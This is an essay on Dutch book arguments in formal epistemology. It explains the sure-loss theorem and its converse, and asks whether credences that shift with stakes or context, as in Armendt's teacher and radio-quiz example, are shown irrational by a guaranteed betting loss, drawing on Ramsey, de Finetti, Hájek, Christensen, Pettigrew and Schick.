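# Does a guaranteed betting loss show that an agent whose probabilities vary with context is irrational?

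## Credences, fair prices and the sure-loss theorem

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to an agent given her own probabilities, that together lose her money whatever happens. Philosophers use the idea to argue that a person's degrees of confidence ought to obey the laws of probability. The argument goes back to Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability" (1926). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that Ramsey mentioned it only in passing, and people have argued ever since about what he meant it to show. Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1930s. Later writers applied it to other questions, including how confidence should change over time and whether it may change with circumstances without new evidence.

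Armendt (2018), in *Deliberation and Pragmatic Belief*, gives an example of that last kind. A student asks a teacher where in Ramsey's essay the example about yellow toadstools comes, and she answers that it is in the last section. A radio station then phones to invite her onto a quiz with a lavish overseas trip as the prize, and asks her the same question. Now she hesitates, wondering whether the example came earlier, where Ramsey discussed beliefs and frequencies. Armendt gives no numbers, but suppose her probability for "last section" was 0.9 with the student and is 0.7 on the phone. Nobody has told her anything about the essay in between, and the only change is how much she stands to gain by being right.

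Two questions about an agent whose probabilities vary with context need separate answers: whether she is incoherent in the Dutch book argument's sense, and whether she would be proved irrational if someone could use her probabilities to arrange a certain loss for her. An agent can be open to a sure loss even if her probabilities never change, and one whose probabilities change with the stakes can still, at each moment, offer nobody a sure profit.

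### Confidence as a price

A credence is an agent's degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. The traditional way to measure one is to offer the agent a bet, such as one that pays 1 unit of money if it rains tomorrow and 0 otherwise. An agent with credence x in rain expects to receive x × 1 + (1 − x) × 0 = x on average from this bet. So x is the most she should pay for the bet and the least she should accept for selling it. The price at which she is equally willing to buy or sell is her fair price. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares finding this price to weighing a chunk of iron against copies of a standard kilogram. At low prices she would rather buy, at high prices she would rather sell, and the price at which the two options balance gives her credence.

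If the bet pays some other amount S, its fair price is S times the credence. An agent with credence 0.6 in rain values a bet that pays 1 at 0.60 and a bet that pays 100 at 60. This calculation assumes that her credence is the same for both bets, which the teacher puts in doubt.

Selling a bet on a claim for x has the same result as buying a bet against the claim for 1 − x. For example, someone who sells a bet on rain for 0.60 loses 0.40 if it rains and gains 0.60 if it stays dry, and so does someone who buys a bet against rain for 0.40.

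The laws that credences are supposed to obey are the probability axioms, in the form that Andrei Kolmogorov gave them in 1933:

1. Every credence lies between 0 and 1.
2. A tautology (a claim that is true by logic alone, such as "either it will rain or it won't") has credence 1.
3. If A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the credence in A plus the credence in B.

Axiom 3 is called additivity. Together with axiom 2, it requires the credences in any claim and its negation to sum to 1.

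### A sure loss over tomorrow's weather

Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.5 that it won't. If a winning bet pays 1, her fair prices for bets on the two outcomes are 0.60 and 0.50. A trader sells her both bets at those prices, so she pays 1.10. Exactly one bet will win, so she gets back 1 and loses 0.10 whether or not it rains.

The trader needs no skill at forecasting. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, Hájek contrasts this case with that of a bookmaker who already knows how every bet will come out. That bookmaker could take an agent's money in the actual world, but the agent would not lose "come what may", since the same bets would have paid her had things gone differently. Here the bets pay her less than she spent on them in every case. The trader also doesn't need to be cunning or know the agent's credences, since she would lose just as much if a well-meaning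 fool happened to sell her those two bets.

If her credences instead summed to less than 1, say 0.6 for rain and 0.3 for no rain, the trader would buy both bets from her for 0.90 in total, and she would owe him 1 whether or not it rained.

Buying a bet on no rain for 0.50 is equivalent to selling a bet on rain for 0.50. So in the original book, the agent is in effect buying a bet on rain at 0.60 and selling the same bet at 0.50, in a single sitting.

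### The theorem

The weather example is an instance of the Dutch book theorem: if an agent's fair prices violate the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees her a loss. The proof shows how to construct such bets for a violation of each axiom.

Suppose first that her credence in some claim is above 1, say 2. She will pay 2 for a bet that returns at most 1, so she loses at least 1. If her credence is below 0, say −1, she will sell the bet at a price of −1, which means paying someone 1 to take it. She owes another 1 if the claim is true, so she loses either 1 or 2.

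For axiom 2, suppose that her credence in a tautology is t, with t less than 1. The trader buys the bet from her for t. The claim is bound to be true, so she has to pay out 1, and loses 1 − t. (If t is greater than 1, the recipe for axiom 1 already applies.)

Additivity takes a little more work. Let A and B be claims that cannot both be true, and let the agent's credences be p in A, q in B and r in "A or B". Suppose that r is less than p + q. The trader sells her a bet on A for p and a bet on B for q, and buys from her a bet on "A or B" for r. Since A and B exclude each other, there are only three cases to check:

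| What happens | Bet on A | Bet on B | Bet sold on "A or B" | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A true, B false | 1 − p | −q | r − 1 | r − p − q |
| A false, B true | −p | 1 − q | r − 1 | r − p − q |
| both false | −p | −q | r | r − p − q |

The total is the same in every row, and it is negative because r is less than p + q. If r is greater than p + q instead, the trader reverses every transaction, so the agent sells the two separate bets, buys the combined one, and loses r − p − q in every row. These two cases cover every violation of additivity. With the numbers in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, p = 0.4, q = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the agent pays 0.60 for two bets that together amount to a bet on "A or B", sells that same bet for 0.50, and loses 0.10.

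The agent considers each bet fair, because its expected value is zero when she calculates it with her own credence in the relevant claim. The loss appears only when the payoffs of all the bets are added together.

### The converse

On its own, the theorem gives no reason to obey the axioms, because it leaves open whether agents who obey them can also be made to lose money for certain. Hájek remarks that anyone who violates a given rule will eventually die, but this is no reason to obey the rule, since people who obey it die too. The argument therefore also needs the converse Dutch book theorem: if an agent's fair prices obey the axioms, no set of bets at those prices loses her money in every case.

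Kemeny, in *Fair bets and inductive probabilities* (1955), and Lehman, in *On confirmation and rational betting* (1955), independently proved the converse. Kemeny combined the two directions, showing that the probability axioms are "necessary and sufficient conditions" for a set of betting rates to be fair. Lehman's paper is also an early printed source for the name "Dutch book", which he reports as bookmakers' slang for a book that loses whatever happens. The origin of the slang seems to be unknown.

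In outline, the proof assumes that the agent's credences obey the axioms and that she trades only at prices that are fair or better by her own reckoning. Each trade then has an expected gain of at least zero, and so do several trades together, because their expected gain is the sum of the separate expected gains. An expected gain is an average of the possible gains, weighted by probabilities that sum to 1. If every possible gain were negative, the average would be negative too, so at least one possible outcome must leave her without a loss.

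*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* also sets out a geometrical proof, due to de Finetti, that establishes both the theorem and its converse. The agent's credences in rain and no rain are represented by the point (0.6, 0.5). Each possible world is also a point, with 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so rain is (1, 0) and no rain is (0, 1). The credences that obey the axioms are exactly the weighted averages of the possible worlds, which here are the points on the straight line between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The agent's point lies off this line. The nearest point on it is (0.55, 0.45), and the step from there to her credences is (0.05, 0.05). That step gives the stakes of the book, which are equal bets on rain and on no rain. Multiplying it by twenty gives the pair of bets that cost her 1.10. If an agent's point is on the line, there is no such step, and whatever stakes the trader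 picks, the agent doesn't lose in at least one of the two worlds.

Both theorems depend on what "sure" means. Someone slightly less than certain that nothing is red and green all over can obey axiom 2 as stated above, since the claim isn't a truth of logic, yet a bet against it cannot win. More awkwardly, if a loss counted as sure whenever known facts guaranteed it, an agent would be open to a sure loss just by being less than fully confident in a known fact. A common repair is to count only losses that don't depend on contingent facts, and to adjust axiom 2 to match. The number of bets also matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kemeny and Lehman allowed only finitely many. These technicalities don't affect the examples here, which need only a handful of bets and elementary logic.

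De Finetti called credences incoherent if they are open to a Dutch book, and coherent otherwise. Given the two theorems, a set of credences is coherent exactly when it obeys the probability axioms.

### What has to be added before anyone is irrational

Both theorems relate a list of prices to a set of payoffs. Neither contains the word "rational", and one could check them without any view about what people ought to believe. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* states explicitly that the theorem is mathematics and that an argument about rational belief also needs philosophical premises.

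Hájek lists the premises needed to get from a sure loss to irrationality. An agent's credences must match her betting prices, or there must at least be some reason why they should. The bets must be acceptable to her as a set and not only one at a time. This requires the package principle, under which an agent who accepts each of several bets singly must value them together at the sum of their separate values. And being open to a sure loss must be a sign of irrationality, preferably of a fault in her beliefs and not just a financial risk. Critics accept the mathematics but have attacked every one of these premises.

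The loss depends on whether the agent bets and on which side she takes. An agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.5 loses nothing if she never bets, and she is certain to gain 0.10 if the trader switches sides on both bets.

### Learning, forgetting and a change of context

The usual rule for changing credences is conditionalization, which uses conditional credences. An agent's credence in H given E is her credence in "H and E" divided by her credence in E, provided the latter isn't zero. In betting terms, it is her fair price for a bet on H that is refunded if E is false. Under conditionalization, when she learns E and nothing stronger, her new credence in H should equal her old credence in H given E.

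Suppose an agent has coherent credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. She also has credence 0.5 that the barometer will fall overnight and 0.4 that it will fall and rain will follow, so her credence in rain given a falling barometer is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. In the morning she finds that the barometer has fallen. If she conditionalizes, her credence in rain rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

All the books described above are synchronic, so the trader can offer every bet at one time. In a diachronic book, he has to offer some bets later than others. Talbott's *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (2008) describes one made of three wagers, the last of which can't be placed with the other two. Diachronic books are the ones that bear on conditionalization, since David Lewis showed that an agent who plans to update in any other way is open to one.

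Conditionalization covers changes in credence that come from gaining evidence, but a credence can also change because the agent has lost evidence or because the context has changed. If the teacher looks up Ramsey's essay and finds the toadstools, she has learned something, and her credence should go to 1 or very near it. Suppose instead that ten years go by, she no longer remembers the essay well, and her credence drifts down to 0.6. Conditionalization can't model this kind of forgetting, because once a claim has credence 1, conditionalizing on anything further leaves it at 1. When the phone rings, she has neither read nor forgotten anything, but her context has changed.

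Whether the phone call is a case of breaking the rule depends on what the rule covers. If conditionalizing on new evidence is the only legitimate way to change a credence, the drop breaks the rule, because she had no new evidence and her credence should have stayed at 0.9. If the rule covers only how to respond to new evidence, it doesn't apply to her.

Real cases are harder to classify than this suggests. In *Stake-Invariant Belief*, Armendt (2007) imagines a man, John, who briefly considers the chance of a storm, leaves home without an umbrella, and then learns that his sister is out at sea in a small sailboat. If he now takes the storm more seriously, that may be because more is at stake. But the news is also evidence about the weather, since his sister might well have stayed ashore without good evidence of clear skies. If she likes some danger, her trip could instead be evidence of a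 storm. Learning the stakes is itself new information, and Armendt distinguishes a change of mind caused by such news from the possibility that interests him, which is a single lasting state of belief whose strength depends on the stakes. In his later paper, he suggests describing such a state by a set of fair prices instead of a single one, with the context determining which price applies.

Stakes also affect things that an observer could easily mistake for belief. When a lot depends on a decision, people put more effort into it, search their memories harder and take more care over what they assert. The teacher might keep her credence of 0.9 and only sound less sure on the radio. She might also recall a half-remembered detail about the essay, which would look more like evidence than like context. So hesitation alone is poor evidence that a credence has changed. A credence is context-dependent,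 in the sense that matters here, if it varies with stakes, framing or the possibilities under consideration while the evidence, as ordinarily understood, stays the same. Armendt's 2007 paper leaves open whether to model belief this way. *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)* defends the view that degrees of belief do depend on context.

### Coherence within a context and constancy across contexts

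Grant that the teacher's credence really did fall, and that her evidence is the same as before. Her credences might then look like this:

| Context | Toadstools in the last section | Toadstools somewhere else | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Talking to the student | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| On the radio quiz | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |

Each row obeys the axioms, so by the converse theorem a trader cannot construct a sure loss for her by dealing with her only while she is talking to the student, or only during the quiz. (The bets should be small, so that they measure her credence without adding much to what is at stake.) She has coherence within a context, meaning that her credences in any one context satisfy the axioms. She lacks constancy across contexts, which would require her to have the same credence in a given claim in every context where her evidence is the same.

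An agent can also be constant without being coherent. The agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain could keep them whatever the stakes, her mood or the wording of the question. She would still lose 0.10 each time someone sold her both bets at prices equal to her credences.

Ramsey distinguished the two, though he called both "consistency". In a passage that Hájek quotes, he wrote that having any definite degree of belief implies "a certain measure of consistency", namely a willingness to bet on a claim at the same odds whatever the stake. He added that obeying the laws of probability implies a further measure of consistency, between the odds on different claims, which prevents anyone from making a book against the agent. Hájek thinks the requirement about stakes is consistency in the sense in which a golfer is consistent, and he doubts that it has anything to do with logic.

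The order of Ramsey's two requirements matters for the teacher's case. Ramsey makes sameness of odds at any stake part of his notion of a definite degree of belief, before he considers whether a book can be made against the agent. Armendt accordingly describes it as a feature of the model of belief that Ramsey and de Finetti handed down. The Dutch book theorem applies to a single list of prices, with one price for each claim, but the teacher has two lists. To be sure of a profit, a trader has to trade with her in both contexts, buying the bet in one and selling it back in the other. Anyone who argues from his profit that she is incoherent needs a reason why the price she would have given the student should still bind her after the phone has rung.

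## The case that exposure to a sure loss reveals irrationality

The argument that a sure loss does reveal irrationality has three premises:

1. An agent's credences fix her fair prices.
2. If her fair prices violate the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees her a loss.
3. An agent who finds every bet in such a set acceptable has a rational defect.

It follows that anyone whose credences violate the axioms has a rational defect. Premise 2 is the Dutch book theorem, so the disagreement is about premises 1 and 3.

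Premise 3 doesn't specify what is wrong with the agent. On the pragmatic reading, the defect is just her exposure to a sure loss. On the diagnostic reading, the loss is only a symptom of the defect, which is typically that she assigns two different values to the same thing.

### What Ramsey and de Finetti claimed

Ramsey's remarks fit the diagnostic reading better. In a passage quoted by Hájek, Ramsey wrote that someone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability would also break the laws of preference, such as the law that anyone who prefers a to b and b to c prefers a to c. Such a person's choice "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him", which Ramsey thought absurd. He added only afterwards that a cunning bettor could arrange a set of bets that would guarantee this person a loss.

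Ramsey also had an account of premise 1. *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (Christensen, 2001) quotes Ramsey's preliminary definition of a degree of belief. If someone is unsure whether p is true, then in her calculations she multiplies any good or bad outcome that depends on p by some fraction, which is her degree of belief in p. De Finetti more bluntly identified credences with betting prices. He wrote that without a definition of that kind, a magnitude remains "at the level of verbal diarrhoea" (quoted in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, Christensen, 1996).

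If a credence is defined as a price, premise 1 is true by definition, and any inconsistency in an agent's prices is an inconsistency in her credences. Defenders who give up this definition need another link between credences and prices.

### The loss as the defect

According to Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a disunified mind*, a pragmatic argument is meant to show that anyone who violates a given constraint can face a decision problem in which she will act to her own guaranteed disadvantage. The obvious objection is that most people never meet a bookie who wants to put them in that position, and anyone who did could refuse to bet.

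Hájek compares the threat of a sure loss to the risk of a painful death in Venice. Only people who go to Venice face that risk, but this is hardly a reason to stay away. A sensible traveller would consider how likely such a death is and how much she wants to go. Similarly, suppose the agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain thinks there is a one in a thousand chance of meeting a trader who will sell her both bets. Her expected loss is a thousandth of 0.10, and the effort of checking her credences for consistency might well outweigh that. A trader who instead bought both bets from her at the same prices would even give her a sure gain, and Hájek bases his mirror-image argument for violating the axioms on this possibility.

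Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter tried to avoid this problem in 1976 with forced betting. The agent must post prices, and her opponent then chooses the size of the bets and which side she takes. Susan Vineberg, in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, replies that even here a sensible price can differ from a sensible credence. Suppose the agent must post a price for a mathematical claim that she knows is either provable or refutable, but has no idea which. Any price strictly between 0 and 1 exposes her to a sure loss. She may do better to post 0 or 1, since she has some chance of being right, but a credence of about 0.5 seems more reasonable than certainty.

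Even a real threat would only give people a practical reason to obey the axioms. Christensen imagines a Bayesian Thought Police who torture anyone with incoherent credences. People would then have an excellent reason to make their credences coherent, but the torture would not show that their reasoning had been faulty. Joyce, in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), likewise holds that the Dutch book argument is unsuitable for justifying a rule about belief because it is pragmatic. He instead argues for the axioms from the accuracy of credences, without mentioning preferences.

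These objections seriously weaken the pragmatic reading but don't affect the diagnostic reading. An agent who turns down every bet still has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain. If those credences conflict, they do so whether or not anyone bets on them.

### Valuing one thing twice

Brian Skyrms, who attributes the diagnostic reading to Ramsey, describes the laws of probability as conditions for "the consistent evaluation of betting arrangements no matter how described". Armendt (1993) locates the flaw in giving "two different choice-guiding evaluations to the same thing" at the same time, which he calls divided-mind inconsistency. On this view, the bookie is a way to dramatize the inconsistency. As Hájek presents it, this version still relies on the Dutch book theorem, but it takes a Dutch book to show that the agent evaluates a single state of affairs inconsistently, depending on how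 someone presents it to her. On this version, her irrationality lies in that inconsistency and not in her exposure to a bookie.

Violations of additivity naturally illustrate the argument. The agent with credences of 0.4 in A, 0.2 in B and 0.5 in "A or B" values the same pattern of payoffs at 0.60 when it comes as two bets and at 0.50 when it comes as one. In the weather example, she values a guaranteed payment of 1 at 1.10 when it is split into a bet on rain and a bet on no rain. Both examples assume the package principle, which critics of the argument reject.

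Other violations are harder to describe in this way. Vineberg considers someone who is less than fully confident in Fermat's Last Theorem, perhaps because she doesn't know it has been proved. If her credence is 0.9, she will sell for 0.90 a bet that is certain to cost her 1. But she has set only one price. Her critic can find a second valuation only by treating the bet on the theorem as the same thing as a guaranteed payment of 1, which she presumably values at 1. The two pay the same amount in every possible case, but she doesn't know this. Hájek asks whether an agent like her is really inconsistent or has only failed to notice a logical equivalence. Someone with credence 0.5 in every claim would also break the axioms, yet she would never give different credences to equivalent claims.

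The usual defence is that the axioms describe an ideal agent who knows every logical truth. Talbott (2005), reviewing Christensen's *Putting Logic in its Place*, points out that this ideal would require anyone who knows the definition of pi to be certain, or nearly so, of its trillionth digit without looking it up. A person with no empirical evidence about the digit could reasonably give each of the ten possibilities a credence of 0.1. So the double-valuation account works best for agents who can see, or easily could see, that the two descriptions are equivalent.

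### Credences that justify prices

Christensen agrees that the loss is a symptom of irrationality but thinks Skyrms and Armendt are wrong to locate the underlying defect in the agent's preferences. Suppose someone is more confident that P than that "P or Q". In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, he questions whether her mistake is fundamentally a defect in her preferences. It would be if credences were just preferences between bets, but credences have many other effects. For example, someone who becomes more confident that there is a stranger in the house becomes more afraid, and her fear has nothing to do with what she would pay for a bet on it.

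He adds that defining credences by preferences conflicts with the purpose of the argument. The laws of probability are interesting as rules for belief only if people can break them, for example by believing P strongly without believing "P or Q" as strongly. But if a strong belief in P can lack its usual connection to other beliefs, it is hard to see why it couldn't also lack its usual connection to bets.

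Colin Howson and Peter Urbach give a version of the argument that does not assume the agent is willing to bet. They identify an agent's credence with the price she considers fair for a bet, meaning one that gives neither side an advantage. By the Dutch book theorem, incoherent prices cannot all be fair. An incoherent agent is therefore committed to claims about fairness that cannot all be true, much like someone with contradictory beliefs.

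One difficulty is that a person can have credences without any concept of a fair bet. Vineberg raises another, that a person can have a credence but deny that the matching price is fair. For example, someone who knows that a claim is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood might have credence 0.5 in it while knowing that the fair price is either 0 or 1.

Christensen's own version avoids both difficulties because it concerns what an agent's credences would justify and assumes nothing about what she actually thinks of a bet. He says that a credence "sanctions as fair" a bet at the matching price, meaning that it justifies the agent, other things being equal, in regarding the bet as fair. He then argues that if a set of prices lets someone construct a sure loss, something is wrong with the prices, and that if a single set of credences sanctions all of those prices, something is wrong with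 the credences too.

### Maher's criticism

Patrick Maher criticized these non-pragmatic versions in 1997. He argued that Howson and Urbach could not explain fairness, as they wanted to, by treating "advantage" as a basic notion unconnected to preference. He also raised two main objections to Christensen's version, which Christensen sets out and answers in his 2001 paper.

One objection concerns the phrase "other things being equal". Until Christensen explains which other things he means, nobody can judge whether credences sanction the matching bets. If other things are not equal, the fault in a set of prices might come from that and not from the credences. Suppose someone has 4 units of money and needs 2 for the bus. She might reasonably accept either of two bets that cost 2 each, but not both, so a loss from taking both would not be evidence against her beliefs.

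Maher's other objection is about adding bets together. He reconstructed the argument so that it applied to single bets and proved that it then needs an extra principle, M, which says that if an agent's credences sanction each of two bets as fair, they also sanction their sum as fair. Some violations of additivity also violate M. So a defender can't support M by appealing to the additivity of credences, since additivity is part of what the argument is supposed to prove.

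Christensen answers the objection about other things being equal by restricting the argument to what he calls simple agents. A simple agent cares only about money and values each additional dollar as much as the last. If he has credence 2/3 in P, he should regard as fair a bet that wins him $1 if P is true and loses him $2 if it is false. He should also regard as fair a bet on the other side that loses him $100 if P is true and wins him $200 if it is false, provided that his credence is still 2/3 at the larger stakes. Considerations such as bus fares no longer affect which bets he should regard as fair, so Christensen can drop the qualification that other things be equal.

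Christensen also points out that M is not one of his premises. His argument concerns sets of prices, and he assumes only that if a simple agent's credences sanction a defective set of prices, the credences are defective. He admits that someone could challenge this assumption too. Consider a simple agent with credence 1/3 in P and 1/3 in not-P. A trader can buy both bets from the agent for 2/3 in total, and the agent will owe 1 whether or not P is true. A critic might say that nothing is wrong with the agent's credences, perhaps because the agent has very little evidence about P either way. Christensen replies that when prices don't fit together, and the value of money can't be the explanation, the natural conclusion is that the credences behind them don't fit together either. He thinks this would appeal even to people who had no opinion about whether probabilities add.

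The reply is stronger than it may look. Suppose the critic says that the agent values a bet on P at 1/3 and a bet on not-P at 1/3, but sensibly values the two together at 1, because together they are certain to pay 1. Then once the agent has bought the bet on P, the bet on not-P must be worth 2/3 to him, twice what it was worth before. Yet neither his evidence about P nor the value of a dollar has changed. The critic might say that the agent dislikes uncertainty and the second bet removes it. But a simple agent cares only about money, so this explanation fails.

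The critic can still say that we have no reason to think a bet's value is independent of the agent's other bets, and that assuming it is amounts to assuming additivity. Restricting the argument to simple agents also doesn't rule out every kind of interference between bets, because buying a bet can change an agent's credences as well as her finances. Wolfgang Schwarz therefore applies the argument only to credences that stay the same when the agent buys or sells the relevant bets. He then needs a further premise to extend the conclusion to the rest of her credences.

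Christensen's argument also has to extend from simple agents to everyone else. Vineberg objects that credences sanction bets only in combination with preferences, so for all Christensen has shown, the same credences might be harmless in someone who wanted different things. He answers that the simple agent's preferences are only a "diagnostic device", and that being more confident in P than in "P or Q" would be a mistake even for a being with no preferences at all. That is plausible, but one can believe it without having heard of the Dutch book theorem. The theorem lends this judgement some support, and Christensen does not claim that it is a knockdown argument. He revised the argument again in his 2004 book, which Maher (2006) criticised.

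### From credences to choices

Pettigrew (2019), in *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning*, discusses "by their fruits" reasoning, which judges an attitude by the choices it produces. In his example, Joachim has credence 0.6 that Sarah is both an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 0.3 that she is an astrophysicist. He will pay £50 for a bet that returns £100 if she is both, and accept £40 for a bet that requires him to pay £100 if she is an astrophysicist. Together, the bets lose him money in every case: £10 if she is both or is not an astrophysicist, and £110 if she is an astrophysicist but not an activist.

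Pettigrew thinks Joachim's credences are intuitively irrational, but he denies that these bets prove it. The argument assumes that credences lead to bets. Pettigrew considers six meanings of "lead to" and argues that none of them makes premises 1 and 3 both true.

Suppose first that credences necessarily produce the matching bets. Then premise 3 is plausible, but premise 1 is false. Joachim might buy bets that Sarah is an astrophysicist at the price that matches his credence, but never sell any. It would still be natural to say that his credence was 0.3, and he would avoid the sure loss.

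Premise 1 is more believable if credences only have to make the matching bets very likely, but the loss may then be unlikely. Pettigrew imagines someone with credence 1/1,001 in each of 1,000 claims, exactly one of which must be true. Each credence has an independent 99 per cent chance of producing the matching bet, so the chance that all 1,000 do is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Even when the loss occurs, the fault might lie in how the person acts on her credences and not in the credences themselves.

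Pettigrew argues that the argument defeats itself if it assumes that credences rationally require or permit the matching bets. If the argument succeeds, Joachim's credences are irrational, so he ought to correct them before he bets. The corrected credences will no longer require or permit him to accept both bets, so premise 1 was false.

The remaining idea is that a credence gives a reason to bet, but other considerations can outweigh that reason. Pettigrew compares credences to two beliefs about a car, that it is two years old and that it has done 200,000 miles. The car's age is a reason to pay £5,000 for it, and its mileage is a reason to sell it for £500. Anyone who acted on both reasons in turn would lose £4,500, but having both beliefs is not irrational.

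A defender of the diagnostic reading can reply that the car buyer's situation differs from Joachim's. The buyer's two beliefs are separate pieces of information about what the car is worth, and she combines them into a single valuation before deciding whether to buy. Joachim's credences are already his overall estimates, given everything he knows. He gives 0.6 to Sarah being both an astrophysicist and an activist, and 0.3 to her being an astrophysicist. The self-defeat problem is also less serious if the argument is about how Joachim values the bets given his present credences, since this leaves open whether he should accept them. But a defender who replies this way can no longer take Joachim's losses as evidence on their own, and has to identify the conflict in his valuations directly.

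### What counts as one option

On the diagnostic reading, then, a sure loss isn't enough by itself to show that an agent is inconsistent. Anyone who uses a Dutch book to show this must establish that she has given one option two different values. There must be two descriptions of a bet, or of a collection of bets, with the same payoffs in every possible case, and she must be in a position to recognise this. Both prices must also express her overall valuation at the same time.

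Someone who will pay 0.60 for a bet on rain and, at the same moment, sell it for 0.50 has clearly given one option two different values. The teacher with the toadstools is a harder case. A trader could sell her a bet on "last section" for 0.90 while she is talking to the student and buy it back for 0.70 during the quiz, for a certain loss of 0.20. The bet is the same, but by the time she sells it she no longer values it at 0.90. If her belief is a single lasting state that yields different prices in different contexts, as Armendt suggests, then in a sense she has both prices all along. Anyone who calls her irrational would then have to show that the bet offered by the student and the bet offered on the radio are one option for her, even though her credence in the claim differs between the two settings.

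## The case that a sure loss proves nothing by itself

The agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain is certain to lose 0.10 if she buys both bets at her fair prices, and certain to gain 0.10 if she sells both. She considers the sales as fair as the purchases. So it isn't obvious why the loss should count against her credences when the gain doesn't count in their favour.

### The guaranteed gain

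Hájek's Czech Book argument starts by reversing every trade in a Dutch book, which turns the agent's sure loss into a sure gain of the same size. So if an agent's fair prices violate the axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees her a gain. No such set exists for an agent who obeys the axioms, because the reversed bets would guarantee her a loss, which the converse theorem rules out. Since only agents who violate the axioms can be sure of a gain at their fair prices, reasoning of the same form as the Dutch book argument leads to the conclusion that rationality requires violating the axioms. Nobody believes that conclusion, so the form can't be valid.

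As Vineberg explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hájek also found a way to break the tie. The theorems above consider only bets at exactly the agent's fair prices, but anyone who would pay 0.60 for a bet would also pay 0.55. Hájek therefore replaces "fair" with "fair or favourable", so an agent accepts any bet whose expected value, by her own credences, is zero or more.

With this change, the trader who buys both weather bets at 0.60 and 0.50 can also trade with a coherent agent. Suppose her credences are 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. She regards the first sale as fair and the second as better than fair, since she gets 0.50 for a bet she values at 0.40. She collects 1.10, pays out 1, and makes the same certain 0.10 as the incoherent agent. But nobody can guarantee her a loss, because the proof of the converse theorem also covers trades that are better than fair.

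| Agent | Bets she accepts | Can she face a sure loss? | Can she get a sure gain? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incoherent | fair only | yes | yes |
| Coherent | fair only | no | no |
| Incoherent | fair or favourable | yes | yes |
| Coherent | fair or favourable | no | yes |

In the top half of the table, incoherence exposes an agent to a sure loss but also gives it the chance of a sure gain, and the two balance. In the bottom half, every agent has the chance of a sure gain, but only the incoherent agent is exposed to a sure loss.

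The repair only re-establishes that one kind of agent faces a danger that the other does not. As with the trip to Venice, that danger may still be too remote to matter.

Vineberg also describes a difficulty with the converse theorem. People have constructed books against agents who obey all three axioms but break some further rule, such as the extension of additivity to infinitely many claims. To say that coherent agents are safe, a defender has to exclude the bets used in those books, for example by allowing only finitely many bets. The defender must then explain why losses from the remaining bets are a special problem, and can't dismiss the excluded bets as irrelevant if he also wants to use Dutch books to argue for the further rules.

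### Whether two bets are worth the sum of their prices

Frederic Schick raised a different objection in 1986, about the package principle, and Henry Kyburg had made a similar one in 1978. In *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, Armendt (1993) discusses Schick's objection at length and fairly sympathetically before replying to it.

Recall the agent with credences of 0.4 in A, 0.2 in B and 0.5 in "A or B", where A and B can't both be true. Write V for the value that she places on a bet. The argument that she is inconsistent needs two equations:

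V(bet on A) + V(bet on B) = V(both bets together) = V(bet on "A or B")

The second equation is hard to dispute. The two bets together pay exactly what the single bet pays, so anyone who sees this and still values the pair differently from the single bet has given one thing two values. The first equation is the package principle, which consistency alone doesn't seem to require. A pair of shoes, for example, is worth more than the sum of what the left and right shoes would each fetch alone.

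Schick's agent accepts the second equation and rejects the first. She values the pair of bets at 0.50, just as she values the single bet on "A or B". If the trader shows her the whole book, she declines, because he is asking 0.60 for something worth 0.50 to her. If he offers her one bet at a time, she buys the bet on A for 0.40. She will then pay only 0.10 for the bet on B, because that is all it adds to what she already owns. She therefore avoids a sure loss without ever giving the same option two values.

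The objection is awkward because the argument identifies her credences with her prices. Given that identification and the second equation, the package principle just is the additivity of credence. A defender who assumes it without further support has assumed what he wanted to prove. (The first two axioms are safe from this objection, since a single bet is enough to punish a violation of either.)

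For some agents, the package principle is simple arithmetic. A bookmaker who sells a customer one bet for 0.40 and another for 0.20 has sold the pair for 0.60, whatever he thinks the pair is worth. The same is true of anyone who promises to trade with anyone else at posted prices. But most people with credences have made no such promise, and Schick can say that their separate prices are only what they would pay for each bet on its own.

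Armendt first sets aside the version in which the trader sells the bets one after another. The axioms are about credences held at one time, so it doesn't matter that buying one bet can change the value of a later one. A counterexample needs an agent whose valuations fail to add up at a single time. Armendt grants that this can happen with money, as in the bus-fare case. In his own version, he would risk $1 to win $6, the price of a cab, on a die landing on 6, and he would make the same bet on a 5. But he wouldn't make both, because if both lost he would have to walk.

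Armendt thinks dollars are a poor measure of what the bettor cares about here. Suppose we measure the payoffs by their real value to him, including the walk, and adjust the bets until each is only just acceptable. If he still refused to take both, the natural reason would be that losses weigh more heavily on him when they come together. But then a doubled loss on a single bet should also weigh more than twice as heavily. Someone who would risk $1 to win $6 on a 5 should hesitate to risk $2 to win $12. So the odds at which he bets on a claim depend on how much is at stake, and he should have objected much earlier, to the assumption that each claim has one betting rate for stakes of every size. Armendt concludes that most doubts about additivity are doubts about this assumption. In his view, someone who has them is rejecting the Bayesian idea of a degree of belief and hasn't found a fallacy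 in the argument.

This is a good reply to someone who accepts that belief doesn't vary with the stakes, but it is much less useful against someone who thinks it does. A defender who wants a Dutch book to show that stake-dependent credences are incoherent can't support the package principle by assuming that credences are independent of stakes.

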